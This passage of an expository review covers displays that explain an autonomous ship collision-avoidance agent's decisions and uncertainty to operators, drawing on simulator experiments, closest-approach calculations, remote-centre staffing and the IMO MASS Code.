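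Most participants also had only one main task and had been trained specifically for it. Someone with spare attention can read another chart without neglecting other work, but an operator ashore may have to read it while answering the radio and watching two other ships.

Reports of low workload are not necessarily misleading. In Tatasciore and colleagues' pooled results, people given high transparency reported lower workload and decided faster, so they had not reduced their workload by taking more time. The most likely explanation is that the charts saved them some calculations.

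### A harder test with Army aviators

A stronger test would give people several tasks at once and measure what they neglect. For a shore centre, researchers could have operators supervise three ships while answering routine radio calls. An agent would explain a manoeuvre by one ship just as another began to drift off course. The researchers would record how long each operator took to notice the drift, how many calls they left unanswered and how long they looked at the explanation.

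No single measure of overload would be enough. A secondary task such as the radio calls shows how much attention is left over, but it also changes the job. A long look at an explanation may mean the operator is confused or the explanation is useful. Pupils widen with mental effort, but they also respond to screen brightness, which makes day and night displays hard to compare. Missed events are the most direct evidence of harm, though researchers need many trials to measure them because real emergencies are rare.

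Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2025) came close to this kind of test in *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*. Twenty-four US Army aviators each completed four sessions of a computer test with four simultaneous tasks, and automation could take over some of the work. The researchers varied whether the display showed the automation's state and reasons, and whether the aviator chose the handover or the system imposed it. They recorded performance, workload ratings, eye movements, pupil size and heart activity.

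The displays with more information significantly increased workload (p = .002) and made the aviators worse at multitasking and monitoring. The aviators were also better at understanding the situation and predicting what would happen next with the plainer displays (p = .005). The extra information did not significantly raise trust. The best combination was a plainer display with a handover the aviator had chosen, and the worst was a display with more information and a forced handover.

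This is the clearest evidence that transparency can overload an operator, but "workload" here combines people's ratings of how hard they had worked with bodily measures and performance, so a drop in multitasking efficiency counts as part of the increase. The tasks were also abstract, and the information described automation that took over work rather than advice about a route. The contrast with the vehicle-choice experiments may come from the number of tasks, the displays or how the researchers measured workload. Testing the same display with one task and then with four would help separate these explanations.

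### Information on demand

Vogl and colleagues recommend plain displays by default, with more information shown on request or only in certain phases of a mission, but their experiment did not test either arrangement.

The direct evidence for information on demand is modest. In Tatasciore and colleagues' experiments, it did not make people more accurate. The researchers also describe another vehicle experiment, which compared information on demand with a display that made people step through all the information in a fixed order. Participants who could choose asked for the fuller information in 68% of trials. They decided faster and trusted the system more, but were about as accurate.

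On-demand information can therefore save time compared with requiring operators to read everything. But it protects less well against mistakes in advice that looks routine, and it works badly when the operator is too busy to notice that an explanation might help.

### Explanations triggered by low confidence

Software can instead decide when to open an explanation. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang (2021) developed a rule for this in *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems*, for a display used by one person to supervise several small drones searching for someone. A drone might detect mist and fly lower and slower, or detect a person and start tracking them.

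In the first design, a detailed box opened whenever a drone changed its behaviour. The researchers showed recordings to 26 students, and 83% could not understand or check all the simultaneous events. In the revised design, the box opened only when the drone's confidence in its decision fell below a set threshold. Otherwise, the display coloured the border of that drone's information panel and showed a short label beside the drone, stating, for example, the event and the action taken.

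The researchers then tested the revised design on 78 online workers, who each watched one of five videos, and seven people with drone experience, who watched all five. In two of the videos, a pair of drones reported mist and a person at about the same time. Among the online workers, 64% understood both events when the display gave only the short labels, compared with 48% when it opened the detailed boxes. Despite this difference, median workload scores were almost the same, at 86 with the labels and 84.5 with the boxes.

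So few people watched each video that a gap of 16 percentage points could easily arise by chance. The comparison also tested short explanations against long ones more than it tested the threshold. No one saw a long series of decisions in which the boxes opened for some decisions and stayed closed for others.

The videos also show a weakness in the rule. A confidence threshold hides the explanation when an agent is wrong but highly confident, which is when the operator may need it most. In the video with short labels, the mist was not real, but the drone's confidence was high enough that no box opened.

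How much this matters depends on how well the agent's confidence predicts its mistakes. With the labels from the vehicle-choice experiment, a display that explained only the "somewhat confident" advice would show 50 explanations per 100 missions and cover 20 of the 25 mistakes. The operator would have half as much to read, but five mistakes would go unexplained, and the operator might take a missing explanation as a sign that nothing is wrong. If confidence were unrelated to accuracy, the same rule would miss half the mistakes.

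Explanations did not reliably help people notice mistakes in the drone study either. In another video, a drone mistook an object for a person, and five of the seven experienced participants accepted the error. When two drones reported events at once and one was wrong, only about 20% of the online workers said they had looked at the video from both. An explanation should therefore make the agent's decision easy to check, for example by including the camera image that led to it, as the detailed boxes did.

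Agrawal and Cleland-Huang also recommend giving priority to behaviour that could endanger the mission. A ship's display could therefore open explanations based on both the agent's confidence and how serious a mistake would be. It would open one for a turn across another ship's bow even at 99% confidence, but could leave one closed for a doubtful label on a distant buoy.

### Displays that adapt to the operator

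A display could also change with the operator's condition. Vogl and colleagues describe the general method for adaptive automation. The system monitors signals such as heart rate, eye movements and the demands of the task, estimates whether the operator is overloaded or underused, and adjusts its help when the estimate crosses a threshold. An adaptive display might use the same estimate to hide secondary details during busy periods and restore them afterwards.

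Most of the available evidence concerns adapting the automation rather than the information on the display. *Teaming With Technology*, a meta-analysis, compares fixed systems with ones that change the level of automation or assistance. Vogl and colleagues also varied how automation took over tasks, but their display either included or left out the extra information for a whole session. Taking a task away from a busy operator reduces the work directly, whereas hiding information reduces only the reading and may remove a fact the operator needs to do the task.

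The aviators' results suggest some caution about automatic changes. They understood the situation much better across handovers they had chosen (p < .001). If the same holds for displays, software that detects overload should offer to simplify the screen instead of doing so without asking. The offer would itself interrupt a busy operator, so a single button that the operator can press at any time may be better than a prompt. Warnings and urgent contacts should stay visible on both the full and simplified screens.

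## Ship simulator studies of autonomous collision avoidance

An operator supervising a ship's collision-avoidance agent has to decide whether the agent's planned manoeuvre will keep the ship safely clear of other ships. Researchers have studied this task with simulations ranging from videos of a chart to full replicas of a ship's bridge.

### What the agent computes and the supervisor checks

A collision-avoidance agent detects the surrounding traffic with its sensors, predicts where each ship will go, and searches for a manoeuvre that is safe and follows the collision regulations. The planner in *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?* (Jose, Madsen and colleagues, 2026) simulates the path that each of many changes of course and speed would produce. For each one, it adds up penalties for collision risk, breaking the rules, leaving the planned course or speed, and departing from the previous command.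 It chooses the manoeuvre with the lowest total and repeats the process every five seconds.

Before approving the manoeuvre, the supervisor needs to check which objects the agent has detected, because the agent cannot account for a fishing boat that its sensors miss. The supervisor also needs to check which rule the agent has applied, because that determines whether the ship should give way or hold its course. The manoeuvre needs enough room and must leave a safe distance between the ships when they pass.

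### How close the ships will pass

To calculate the passing distance, let r be the other ship's position relative to the supervised ship, and let v be its relative velocity (the other ship's velocity minus the supervised ship's). After a time t, the relative position is r + vt, and the square of the distance is |r|² + 2t(r·v) + t²|v|². The dot product r·v is the product of the two eastward parts plus the product of the two northward parts. The distance is smallest when 2(r·v) + 2t|v|², the rate at which its square changes, is zero. This gives two formulas:

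time to closest approach = −(r·v) / |v|²

distance at closest approach = |r + v × time to closest approach|

A negative time means that the ships are already moving apart.

Suppose an autonomous ship plans to head due north at 12 knots. Another ship is 4 nautical miles east and 5 north of it, heading due west at 12 knots. With the eastward component first, the other ship's relative position is r = (4, 5) and its relative velocity is v = (−12, 0) − (0, 12) = (−12, −12). Then r·v = −48 − 60 = −108 and |v|² = 288, so the ships are closest after 108/288 = 0.375 hours, or 22.5 minutes. The relative position is then (4 − 4.5, 5 − 4.5) = (−0.5, 0.5), so the other ship has crossed ahead and is about 0.71 nautical miles away.

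The plan looks safe if the operator's instructions require at least 0.5 miles, but the agent has only estimated the other ship's course, and a small error in that estimate changes the result considerably.

| Other ship's true course | Time to closest approach (minutes) | Passing distance (nautical miles) |
|---|---|---|
| 260° | 20.9 | 0.15 |
| 265° | 21.7 | 0.43 |
| 270° (estimate) | 22.5 | 0.71 |
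| 275° | 23.4 | 0.98 |
| 280° | 24.4 | 1.26 |

With an error of up to 5° either way, the passing distance could be anything from 0.43 to 0.98 miles. If every course in that range were equally likely, the ships would have about a 13% chance of passing closer than 0.5 miles.

Software cannot always find the range by checking only the two extreme courses. With an error of up to 15°, the extremes give distances of 0.13 and 1.53 miles, but the ships would collide on a course between them, at about 257°.

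The formulas also treat ships as points and assume that both hold their course and speed, so a ship that turns deliberately can end up far outside a range based on tracking errors. In *Cognitive Demands of Collision Avoidance in Simulated Ship Control* (Hockey, Healey and colleagues, 2003), operators steered through 100 six-minute trials on a radar simulator. The demands on them rose markedly in emergencies where other ships broke the rules.

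The better an agent's manoeuvres cope with errors in its picture of the situation, the less accurate that picture needs to be. *Leveraging Collision Avoidance Robustness to Establish Situational Awareness Requirements* (Løvoll, Karolius and colleagues, 2025) proposes using a traffic simulator to determine the accuracy required.

### Three displays of the same range

A display could show the predicted passing distance as a single figure, "0.7 nm". The operator could compare this with the 0.5 nm limit at once, but the figure would be the same whether the agent's estimate of the other ship's course was exact or accurate only to within 10°. Displaying "0.4–1.0 nm" instead would take little extra space and show that the plan might break the limit.

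A designer could instead fade the other ship's icon as the range widens, but this would not show whether the uncertainty matters. A range about 0.55 miles wide, as in the example, matters when the expected distance is 0.7 miles but hardly matters when it is 5 miles, and the icon would be equally faint in both cases. It would also be harder to see when the ship was dangerously close.

A band on the chart can show both the range and the limit, but it must account for time. In the example, the ships' tracks cross 5 miles ahead of the autonomous ship, and the other ship reaches that point five minutes before it does. A band around the other ship's track would overlap the autonomous ship's track and wrongly suggest that the ships will collide.

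The designer can avoid this by drawing the other ship's possible paths relative to the autonomous ship. The paths form a wedge that passes between 0.43 and 0.98 miles from the autonomous ship, so the operator can see one edge cut into a 0.5-mile circle around it. Wedges for ten ships would cover much of the chart, so the display might draw only those that touch the circle.

The wedge seems the best of the three for judging the manoeuvre, with the range printed beside it for precision. No published experiment appears to have compared them. The closest support comes from a study by Kirschenbaum and colleagues, in which submarine officers located a contact more accurately with an area on a map than with a table.

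### Showing which courses are safe

An ecological display can show every safe course at once, as solution space diagrams do in air traffic control. In the example, the autonomous ship travelling at 12 knots would pass within 0.5 miles of the other ship on any course from about 338° to 356°. Allowing for an error of 5° in the other ship's course widens this range to between 333° and 001°.

If the display shades the first zone darkly and the extra margins lightly, the planned course of 000° falls just inside a light margin. The operator can see that the plan is doubtful and that a small turn to starboard would fix it. A 10° turn would raise the expected passing distance to 1.26 miles and the smallest likely distance to 0.98 miles. These figures assume that the ship changes course instantly, which is unrealistic for a large ship.

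By 2006, researchers in Japan were testing a display with cone-shaped danger zones on a ship-handling simulator. *Using Augmented Reality to Improve Collision Avoidance and Resolution* describes a later, related ecological interface that shows navigators which combinations of course and speed would keep them out of another ship's protected zone. Its designers expected better situation awareness and fewer near misses, but they did not measure either. The case for ecological displays in ship collision avoidance therefore still depends heavily on results from other fields.

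### Building a display in layers

Koen van de Merwe's doctoral research, summarised in *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, is the most systematic work on displays for supervising these agents. After reviewing the literature, van de Merwe and colleagues observed and interviewed 11 navigators to find out what information a supervisor would need. They produced a list but did not determine how much of it to show at once.

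*Towards an approach to define transparency requirements for maritime collision avoidance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues, 2023) sorted the list using Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens' model of information processing. The model has four stages, which are gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do and doing it.

*Operationalising Automation Transparency for Maritime Collision Avoidance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues, 2023) then turned the first three stages into layers on a radar screen, starting with the decision. The researchers expected that supervisors would want to know whether the agent could avoid the collision before looking into its reasoning.

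| Layer | What it adds to the screen |
|---|---|
| Decision | The planned track for the next 18 minutes, current and next actions, and whether the ship intends to give way |
| Analysis | The most dangerous ship in red and other relevant ships in orange, the type of encounter, where the ship has room to manoeuvre, and the factors behind its choice of safe speed |
| Input data | Identifiers and classifications for all detected targets, and the status of the sensors |

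Showing the decision first keeps the screen simple, but an operator who saw only the decision layer would not know that the agent had overlooked a second ship. With the input layer, the operator could compare the marked targets with the radar picture and notice a ship without a marker. The paper describes sensor status indicators, but no range for the passing distance or confidence level for a classification.

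To test the layers, a navigator with five years' experience created 70 traffic situations in a desktop simulator. These included crossing, head-on and overtaking encounters, as well as some situations with no risk of collision. In the complex situations, other ships or objects limited how a ship could manoeuvre. Two independent navigators spent a day and a half checking whether the situations were realistic and whether the ship should give way. In a second workshop, two navigators looked at five situations with the layers added and explained aloud what they thought the agent would do.

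The researchers kept the situations manageable by allowing a direct conflict with only one ship at a time. They also left out bad weather and technical failures, which are among the main reasons an agent's picture of the traffic might be wrong.

### The experiment with 34 navigators

In the main experiment, reported in *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload* (van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues, 2024), 34 navigators interpreted information from a collision-avoidance agent in 16 traffic situations. The situations had two levels of complexity, and the information had four levels of transparency, which differed in how much they showed of the agent's decisions, planned actions, reasoning and input data.

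| | Effect of more transparency | Effect of more complex traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Situation awareness | Better | Worse |
| Mental workload | No increase | Higher |
| Time to understand the agent's decision and plan | Longer when the display showed its reasoning | Longer |

Transparency also helped navigators maintain one part of situation awareness in complex traffic. Those with more information still understood the agent's reasoning well, although complexity raised their workload and slowed them down.

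These results are more relevant to ships than results from student experiments, because the participants were navigators and the display resembled a radar screen. But their task was to understand the agent, and a display that shows the agent's reasons makes questions about those reasons easier to answer. A navigator could answer them correctly and still not notice that the agent had applied the wrong rule. So the experiment is good evidence that the layers help people follow an agent, but weaker evidence that they help people catch its mistakes.

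The extra reading time matters only when time is short. In the worked example, ten more seconds of reading would bring the ships about 90 metres closer, which matters little with 22 minutes left. In a harbour, with a ferry a minute away, the same ten seconds could take up much of the time available for a safe turn. Van de Merwe and colleagues therefore advise developers to be careful when using these displays for urgent decisions.

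### Intentions, alternatives and rules

Other simulator studies have had less consistent results. Madsen and colleagues began with a plain display that showed seven senior deck-officer students a suggested manoeuvre as a dotted red line on an electronic chart. In *Improving decision transparency in autonomous maritime collision avoidance* (Madsen, Brandsæter and colleagues, 2024), nautical students and licensed navigators used displays with added labels, diagrams and simulations.

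The participants preferred the layers that helped them foresee what would happen next. However, the layers did not improve all three parts of situation awareness, and the researchers saw a tendency towards passive decision-making. How much people like a display is therefore not a reliable way to judge it. A clear prediction may help an operator spot a bad plan, but it may also make the operator content to watch without intervening.

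Jose and colleagues tried to make explanations more useful by comparing the agent's manoeuvre with an alternative. Their software finds the best alternative of a given type, such as a turn to port, and identifies the cost on which the chosen manoeuvre has the greatest advantage. It then expresses that cost in terms a navigator would use, such as passing distance. These invented costs show how it works:

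| Cost | Turn to starboard (chosen) | Slow down (alternative) |
|---|---|---|
| Collision risk | 2 | 5 |
| Breaking the rules | 0 | 1 |
| Leaving the planned course and speed | 3 | 2 |
| Total | 5 | 8 |

The two manoeuvres differ most in collision risk, so the explanation would be that the turn gives a larger passing distance than slowing down. It would leave out that slowing down stays closer to the original plan, because the method selects only from criteria on which the chosen manoeuvre is better. The explanation is accurate but one-sided, which could matter to an operator deciding whether to overrule the agent.

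Four experienced officers each watched videos of four encounters and accepted or declined the agent's manoeuvre in each. They generally found the comparisons useful for understanding the agent, but were less sure they had enough information to decide. All four accepted the manoeuvre in both single-ship encounters. In an encounter with two oncoming ships, three declined it because they wanted to contact the other ships and agree on a manoeuvre that would break a collision rule. The explanation could not have resolved this disagreement because the planner could not negotiate.

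The officers' ratings also suggested that explanations added work. One officer ignored them in a simple encounter because the planned track was clear enough, while another thought explanations could save time in complex traffic. Three of the four wanted to choose the alternative themselves. One pointed out that navigators rarely slow down to avoid a collision, so they may not need a comparison with a slower speed. With four participants and no other display for comparison, the study can suggest improvements but cannot show that the explanations lead to better decisions.

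A short explanation before the task may also help. In their first ship experiment, Pharmer and colleagues told 72 students that the decision aid took the collision rules into account. The students followed its correct advice to turn left, against the usual rule, 61% of the time, compared with 48% in an earlier experiment. They also followed wrong advice less often, 68% compared with 85%. Because the earlier aid had ignored the rules, the improvement may have come from the new aid, the explanation or both.

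Attitudes are easier to collect than decisions, but they are less conclusive evidence. *Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations* (Jirak et al., 2026) analysed 66 completed surveys, about half of them from captains and officers of the watch. Respondents saw still images of a simple encounter and an ambiguous one. They then saw the images again, this time with an assistant's decision and the importance of speed and rudder in reaching it.

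Trust was about the same in both encounters (p = .94), and most respondents said the assistant had not changed what they intended to do. Because the assistant's advice was always right, the survey could not test whether trust would fall when the advice was wrong. In written comments, respondents worried about faulty sensors, false satellite positions and junior officers who would stop judging traffic for themselves.

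### Uncertainty remains almost untested

The ship studies have mostly tested explanations of an agent that had correct information. Jose and colleagues, for example, assumed that the agent had perfect information about the other ships' positions. No published experiment appears to have isolated how showing uncertainty about a detection or classification, through opacity or another sign, affects professional mariners supervising a collision-avoidance agent.

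The second experiment by Pharmer and colleagues comes closest. Students in it did not benefit from seeing a similar aid's confidence, but the confidence figures did not show how much the aid's accuracy varied.

| Encounters | Confidence shown | Advice that was right |
|---|---|---|
| Difficult | 65–69% | 7 of 12 |
| Moderate | 70–74% | 8 of 11 |
| Easy | 75–80% | 9 of 9 |

The aid was always right in easy encounters and right 58% of the time in difficult ones, but the confidence figures differed by at most 15 points. A student had little reason to treat a confidence figure of 75% very differently from one of 69%. Figures that matched the aid's true accuracy might have been more useful, so the result is only weak evidence against showing confidence figures on ships.

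*Nautical Collision Avoidance* (Wickens, Williams and colleagues, 2019) studied uncertainty in the situation itself. In its second experiment, online participants had to avoid a cargo ship that sometimes turned unpredictably. A useful next study would give navigators the same task with either a single predicted track or a wedge of possible tracks, and measure how early they turn and how close they pass.

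Reviews have proposed displays that could be tested in this way. *A state-of-the-art review of AI decision transparency for autonomous shipping* (Madsen and Kim, 2024) lists visualisation, strategies and technology as the three main approaches. Zhang and colleagues, who reviewed 100 studies, recommend showing closest-approach risks on the chart and using heatmaps to show how robust a plan is. In the worked example, a heatmap might colour each course by the smallest passing distance possible given the tracking errors, so 000° would look worse than 010°.

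### Quiet watches and rare failures

Simulators let researchers put many people in the same dangerous situation without risking a ship. Researchers can also pause the simulation to ask questions, or change one part of a display while keeping the traffic identical. Simulators are much less suited to reproducing hours in which nothing happens.

Veitch, Alsos and colleagues (2024) tried to include some of this waiting in *Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels*. Their 32 participants, a mix of navigators and computer gamers, watched one or three simulated vessels for either 5 or 30 minutes before they had to intervene. The automation detected the problem and handed over control in the first intervention, but participants had to detect the problem and take over themselves in the second.

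The longer wait affected boredom but had only minor effects on performance. Participants did worse with three vessels than with one, with 20 seconds to act than with 60, and without a decision aid. Neither navigators nor gamers did better overall.

The small effect of waiting is reassuring only for waits of about half an hour. An operator several hours into a night shift may be tired as well as bored, and may have gone months without seeing a failure. Participants in an experiment usually expect something to go wrong, and in this one they had all dealt with one problem before they had to detect the second themselves.

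Rare failures are also hard to study in experiments. If an agent makes one serious mistake in every 1,000 encounters, an experiment in which 34 navigators each see 16 encounters has a 58% chance of including no such mistakes. Researchers therefore have to make failures more common, which gives participants more reason to check the agent than they would have at sea.

Giving each participant a single unexpected failure would be more realistic but would provide little data. Even if all 32 participants in an experiment caught the failure, the share of operators who would miss it could still be as high as 9% (at 95% confidence).

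Failures can also come from how working equipment interacts. *Human factor issues during remote ship monitoring tasks* describes trials in which six people supervised simulated uncrewed cargo ships using a prototype built on a complete ship's bridge system. The researchers concluded that human-factors problems could remain even when designers assume that every component is reliable. Testing a new display by itself may not reveal such problems.

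In a stronger simulator test, qualified operators would work several full shifts with routine traffic and other duties. Each would use either a standard display or one that showed the agent's uncertainty, and would face one unannounced failure, such as a wrongly classified vessel. The researchers would measure how long operators took to notice the failure and how close the ships came. Such a test would be expensive because each operator's shifts would yield only one failure to analyse, and detecting a modest difference between the displays would require many operators.

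## Remote operation centres: interviews, prototypes, practice and rules

Interviews and prototype trials can show what remote supervision involves, what information mariners expect and whether they would accept a new display. But preference does not reliably predict performance, so these methods cannot show whether a particular encoding improves decisions.

### What mariners ask to see

In 2014 Thomas Porathe, a researcher in Norway, and two colleagues interviewed six bridge officers about the information they would need to supervise a ship from shore. *Enhancing operator situational awareness through enhanced design of Shore Control Centre interface* (Arholm, 2019) reports that the interviews produced 165 items in nine categories, from the voyage plan to the cargo. An operator with six ships would then have 990 items to follow.

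For a centre at the Dutch research institute MARIN, Arholm expected 12 kinds of information to be enough. The list included the planned route, the ship's mode and the weather, but not the agent's reasons or its uncertainty. Mariners and designers may overlook the last two because a conventional bridge has no autonomous agent to explain.

*Information at Hand* (Arvidsson, 2025), from Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, presents a portable display for a semi-autonomous passenger ferry. The navigator stays on board but can do other jobs while software steers. Maritime professionals evaluated two prototypes, and their comments led to guidelines on situation awareness, transparency, detecting anomalies and giving information that people can act on. The professionals valued early warning because more time to react makes the ferry safer.

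Arvidsson also asked how serious various anomalies would be, and most did not fit clearly into one category. A low battery, for example, might be minor at the quay and serious halfway across. A display that gives each fault a fixed colour would not show this difference. The prototypes did not control a real ferry, so the study shows what the professionals valued but not how quickly or safely they would take over.

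Working pilots have given some support for showing uncertainty. *Design Principles for Human–Autonomy Interaction in the Maritime Domain* (Saghafian, Park and colleagues, 2025) summarises a survey by Westin and Lundberg of 69 Swedish maritime pilots, who guide ships through confined waters. The pilots carry portable units that predict the ship's course. They used the predictions often and valued them, but many had taught themselves to use the tool and had difficulty detecting sensor errors. The survey's design advice includes showing the prediction's sensor inputs, uncertainty and reliability. The survey did not test a display that shows this information.

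Younger and less experienced pilots reported more trust in the predictor. But reported trust can differ from actual reliance. Arholm cites a 1994 experiment by Riley in which aircraft pilots over-relied on automation more often than students did, on a task unrelated to flying. Experienced mariners may therefore be good judges of what the work requires and still accept bad advice from automation.

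Preferences also depend on a person's job. In another study that Saghafian and colleagues review, traffic-centre operators and people on the ship's bridge gave conflicting feedback after trying services for exchanging information between ships and shore. A display that navigators approve of may therefore not suit a shore centre.

### How many ships one operator can supervise

A common planning figure is six ships per operator, which comes from MUNIN, a European research project on uncrewed merchant ships that ran from 2012 to 2015. Porathe (2022), in *Remote Monitoring of Autonomous Ships*, explains that the figure came from a schedule in which an operator would check each ship for ten minutes every hour. The plan assumed open ocean with very little traffic, and operators would take fewer ships in busier waters.

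This schedule leaves each ship unchecked for 50 minutes at a time. Suppose a problem starts at a random moment, the software does not detect it, and the operator notices it only when checking that ship. The average delay would be about 21 minutes, during which a ship travelling at 12 knots would cover about 4 nautical miles. In the worst case, it would cover 10 nautical miles. The plan therefore depends heavily on the software detecting when the operator needs to intervene.

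Arholm describes a different version of the MUNIN schedule, with five minutes for each ship, then half an hour watching all six. The project's report did not explain how the schedule was tested, and it marked the results as inconclusive.

Arholm then had 13 people with maritime experience supervise one, three or six simulated vessels at MARIN. Each person worked through four scenarios, three of which contained an incident. Those with three or six vessels reported lower situation awareness and higher workload than those with one. Arholm concluded that the interface did not support situation awareness for more than one vessel. This conclusion depends on self-ratings from groups of only four or five people. Another interface might allow a different number of vessels.

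In the simulator experiment by Veitch and colleagues, people performed worse with three vessels than with one. Saghafian and colleagues describe an experiment by Li and others in which each operator managed two vessels. Experience and time of day significantly affected performance and workload, but task difficulty made little difference. Operators may therefore be able to manage fewer ships safely at night than by day. MUNIN had proposed a chain of centres around the world so that operators could always work in daylight.

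Using bridge equipment unchanged may reduce the number further. Saghafian and colleagues report that in a study of remote monitoring of six cargo ships, conventional charts, radar and cameras led to poorer situation awareness, slower decisions and more bias towards the automation. Participants had difficulty verifying what they saw.

Little public information is available about working centres, and most of these figures come from plans and simulations. Trials of crewless and remotely operated ships are becoming more common, according to IMO, but some keep a person on board. Arvidsson recounts that a technician travelled on every crossing during a three-week public trial of the autonomous ferry milliAmpere2 in Trondheim, Norway.

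IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (2026) sets no maximum number of ships per operator. It requires a centre to have a separate document on minimum staffing for each ship, and a master plan if it operates several. If a centre approved for one ship wants to add a second, the authorities may need to review the assumptions behind the approval.

### What triggers a call for help

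The code lists events that should produce an alert. These include entering a fallback state, failing to reach one, losing a backup system, and a fault at the shore centre. A fallback state is a planned safe response, such as stopping or holding position, for when the ship can no longer operate within its limits. An alert should also sound when an essential system exceeds, or is about to exceed, the conditions it was designed for.

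Deciding when a system is "about to exceed" its limits can require a prediction, so uncertainty affects when the system alerts the operator. Suppose a ship's navigation system works safely in waves up to 2.5 metres high and the forecast is 2.2 metres. If forecast errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.3 metres, the waves have about a 16% chance of exceeding the limit. Software that compares only the central forecast with the limit would give no alert. A display could show the range of likely wave heights beside the limit, so the operator can prepare to take over or choose another route.

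The code also covers screens that show alerts from several ships. These screens should group the alerts by ship and let an operator pass one ship's alerts to another workstation. This would help an operator who is dealing with a possible collision when an engine fault alert comes in from a second ship.

These arrangements do not help when the software fails to detect a problem. Arholm cites a ship experiment by Pazouki and others with 12 participants. All but one of those without special training missed an automation failure that triggered no alarm. The study was small, but it measured what people detected rather than what they thought they would detect.

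### A display for the first seconds after an alarm

Porathe designed the "Quickly Getting into the Loop Display" for an operator who has been attending to other ships when an alarm sounds. It opens automatically and always shows the same information in the same place, so operators can learn where to look.

| Part of the display | What it shows | What the operator can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Classification icon | The other ship's type, size and aspect, or a symbol for a mechanical failure or navigation hazard | What kind of problem this is |
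| Countdown | The time left, as a number and a graphic | When the automation will act |
| Weather symbol | Visibility, wind and current | Which collision rules apply and how the ship may move |
| Text | The problem, the relevant rule or checklist, and the planned action | How the agent interprets the situation |
| Map or camera view | The surroundings, or a diagram of a faulty system | Whether the agent's interpretation looks right |

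A yellow border marks information, an orange border marks warnings and a red border marks alarms. In Porathe's example, another ship approaching from port should give way but has not. The collision regulations allow the autonomous ship to act once it is clear that the other ship is not giving way. The display shows that the autonomous ship will manoeuvre in 36 seconds, and the operator can order the manoeuvre immediately.

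If the operator does not respond or the link fails, the automation carries out its plan. Porathe wanted to avoid a sudden handover to someone who does not yet understand the situation. He cites the loss of Air France flight 447 in 2009, which killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors, and the automation handed control to pilots who could not make sense of their screens.

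Automation that acts without human approval can also cause trouble. In 2019 the cruise ship *Viking Sky* lost all its engines in a storm off Norway with more than 1,300 people on board. Investigators found that low oil levels, combined with the ship's rolling and pitching, had caused the engines to shut down automatically. Porathe suggests that the crew should perhaps have been able to keep them running for another 30 to 40 minutes, even at the risk of ruining them. An ecological display that showed the oil level against the amount needed in heavy seas might have let the crew see the danger before they sailed into the storm.

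Both accidents involved craft with crews on board. They support the case for showing what automation is doing and what it needs, but neither tested Porathe's display.

The 36-second countdown may leave too little time to check a wrong plan. An operator has to read several parts of the display, compare them with the map and decide whether to intervene. Participants in the experiment by Veitch and colleagues did worse with 20 seconds to act than with 60. The countdown protects against a slow response when the automation is right, but it also limits the time an operator has to stop a wrong plan.

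An earlier version made the alternatives easier to compare. In *Human-Automation Interaction for Autonomous Ships*, Porathe drew the agent's chosen course as a solid green line and other courses that follow the collision rules as dashed green lines. Yellow and red lines marked courses that break the rules. The operator could choose a different course by clicking on it.

The chosen course also had a "certainty index" of 98. Porathe did not define the index, so an operator could not tell whether it referred to the identity of the other ship, the choice of rule or the result of the manoeuvre. If it meant a 98% chance of avoiding a collision, one in 50 such manoeuvres would end in a collision, an unacceptable risk despite the high index.

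If the link fails, a copy of the ship's decision software keeps running ashore and simulates what the ship is probably doing. Porathe expects this simulation to go out of date quickly. The ship still receives new sensor readings that the copy lacks, so the two may soon make different decisions. A designer would need to label the picture clearly as a simulation and show how long ago the last real data arrived.

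The display also depends on the software to detect and diagnose the problem. Porathe acknowledges that the display will not open if the software detects nothing, and will show irrelevant information if the diagnosis is wrong. A camera view could help an operator catch a wrong diagnosis, but only after an alarm.

Porathe developed the first version without interviewing users because of pandemic restrictions. The 2022 paper presents the later version as work in progress, with testing still to come. The design is well reasoned, but neither paper gives evidence that it helps operators understand a situation faster or make better decisions.

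### What the MASS Code requires of a display

The voluntary code took effect on 1 July 2026. IMO plans to learn from its use and adopt a mandatory version by July 2030, which would come into force on 1 January 2032. Designers can therefore still influence the binding rules with evidence from trials.

Several of the code's principles support agent transparency. Operators should be able to interpret what the system tells them, check its decisions where appropriate, and override it. They should have ample time and enough information to understand the situation before taking control. The controls for overriding the navigation system should be simple, work immediately and be independent of that system.

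The code's chapters do not specify how to show an agent's confidence or environmental uncertainty, but they do call for "accurate, timely, sufficient and unambiguous information". This wording does not rule out showing uncertainty, for example as a range of possible passing distances. A faded ship symbol would be harder to justify, because an operator might take it to mean an old position, a doubtful identity or a low risk.

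Designers should use a human-centred method that accounts for the operators' skills, tasks and workplace. Remote operators should also help validate the system in realistic scenarios before it receives its certificates. These provisions make user testing part of the approval process but do not require comparing displays. A centre could show that operators can use a faded icon without finding out whether they would do better with a question mark.

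The code could also lead to better evidence from accidents. Under the code, ships and centres should keep detailed data for at least 30 days, including records of automated decisions and remote operation. If the records also include what was on the operator's screen, investigators could compare what the agent detected with what the operator could see.

### Why designers cannot freely fade or resize a chart symbol

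Several bodies set the rules for symbols on ships' displays, according to the *Draft guideline on portrayal of VTS information* from IALA, the international organisation for aids to navigation. The International Hydrographic Organization's S-52 standard covers symbols on electronic charts. The International Electrotechnical Commission's IEC 62288 standard covers symbols for the automatic identification system (AIS), which ships and navigation aids use to broadcast information such as their position. IMO also publishes guidelines on navigation symbols.

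European Union rules for marine equipment refer to IEC 62288, so manufacturers cannot treat it as optional. The European Commission's *Union submission to the 13th session of the International Maritime Organization's Sub-Committee* (2026) gives a safety reason for common symbols. In 2015, German investigators analysing an accident found that one ship's radar had displayed an AIS symbol that neither the equipment's instructions nor IMO's guidelines explained. They concluded that unfamiliar symbols could cause confusion and misjudgement.

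The submission proposes adding newer symbols from the IEC standard to IMO's guidelines. In these symbols, many of the visual properties that a designer might use for uncertainty already have a meaning:

| Visual property | Existing use |
|---|---|
| Dashed outline | A virtual navigation aid, which appears on the screen but has no physical buoy |
| Thick solid line | An outline drawn to true scale, or a target reported by a traffic centre |
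| Yellow | A navigation aid with a fault, or a distress location |
| Diagonal line across a target | A traffic centre's target with no reported course |
| Size of a true-scale outline | The physical size of the object |
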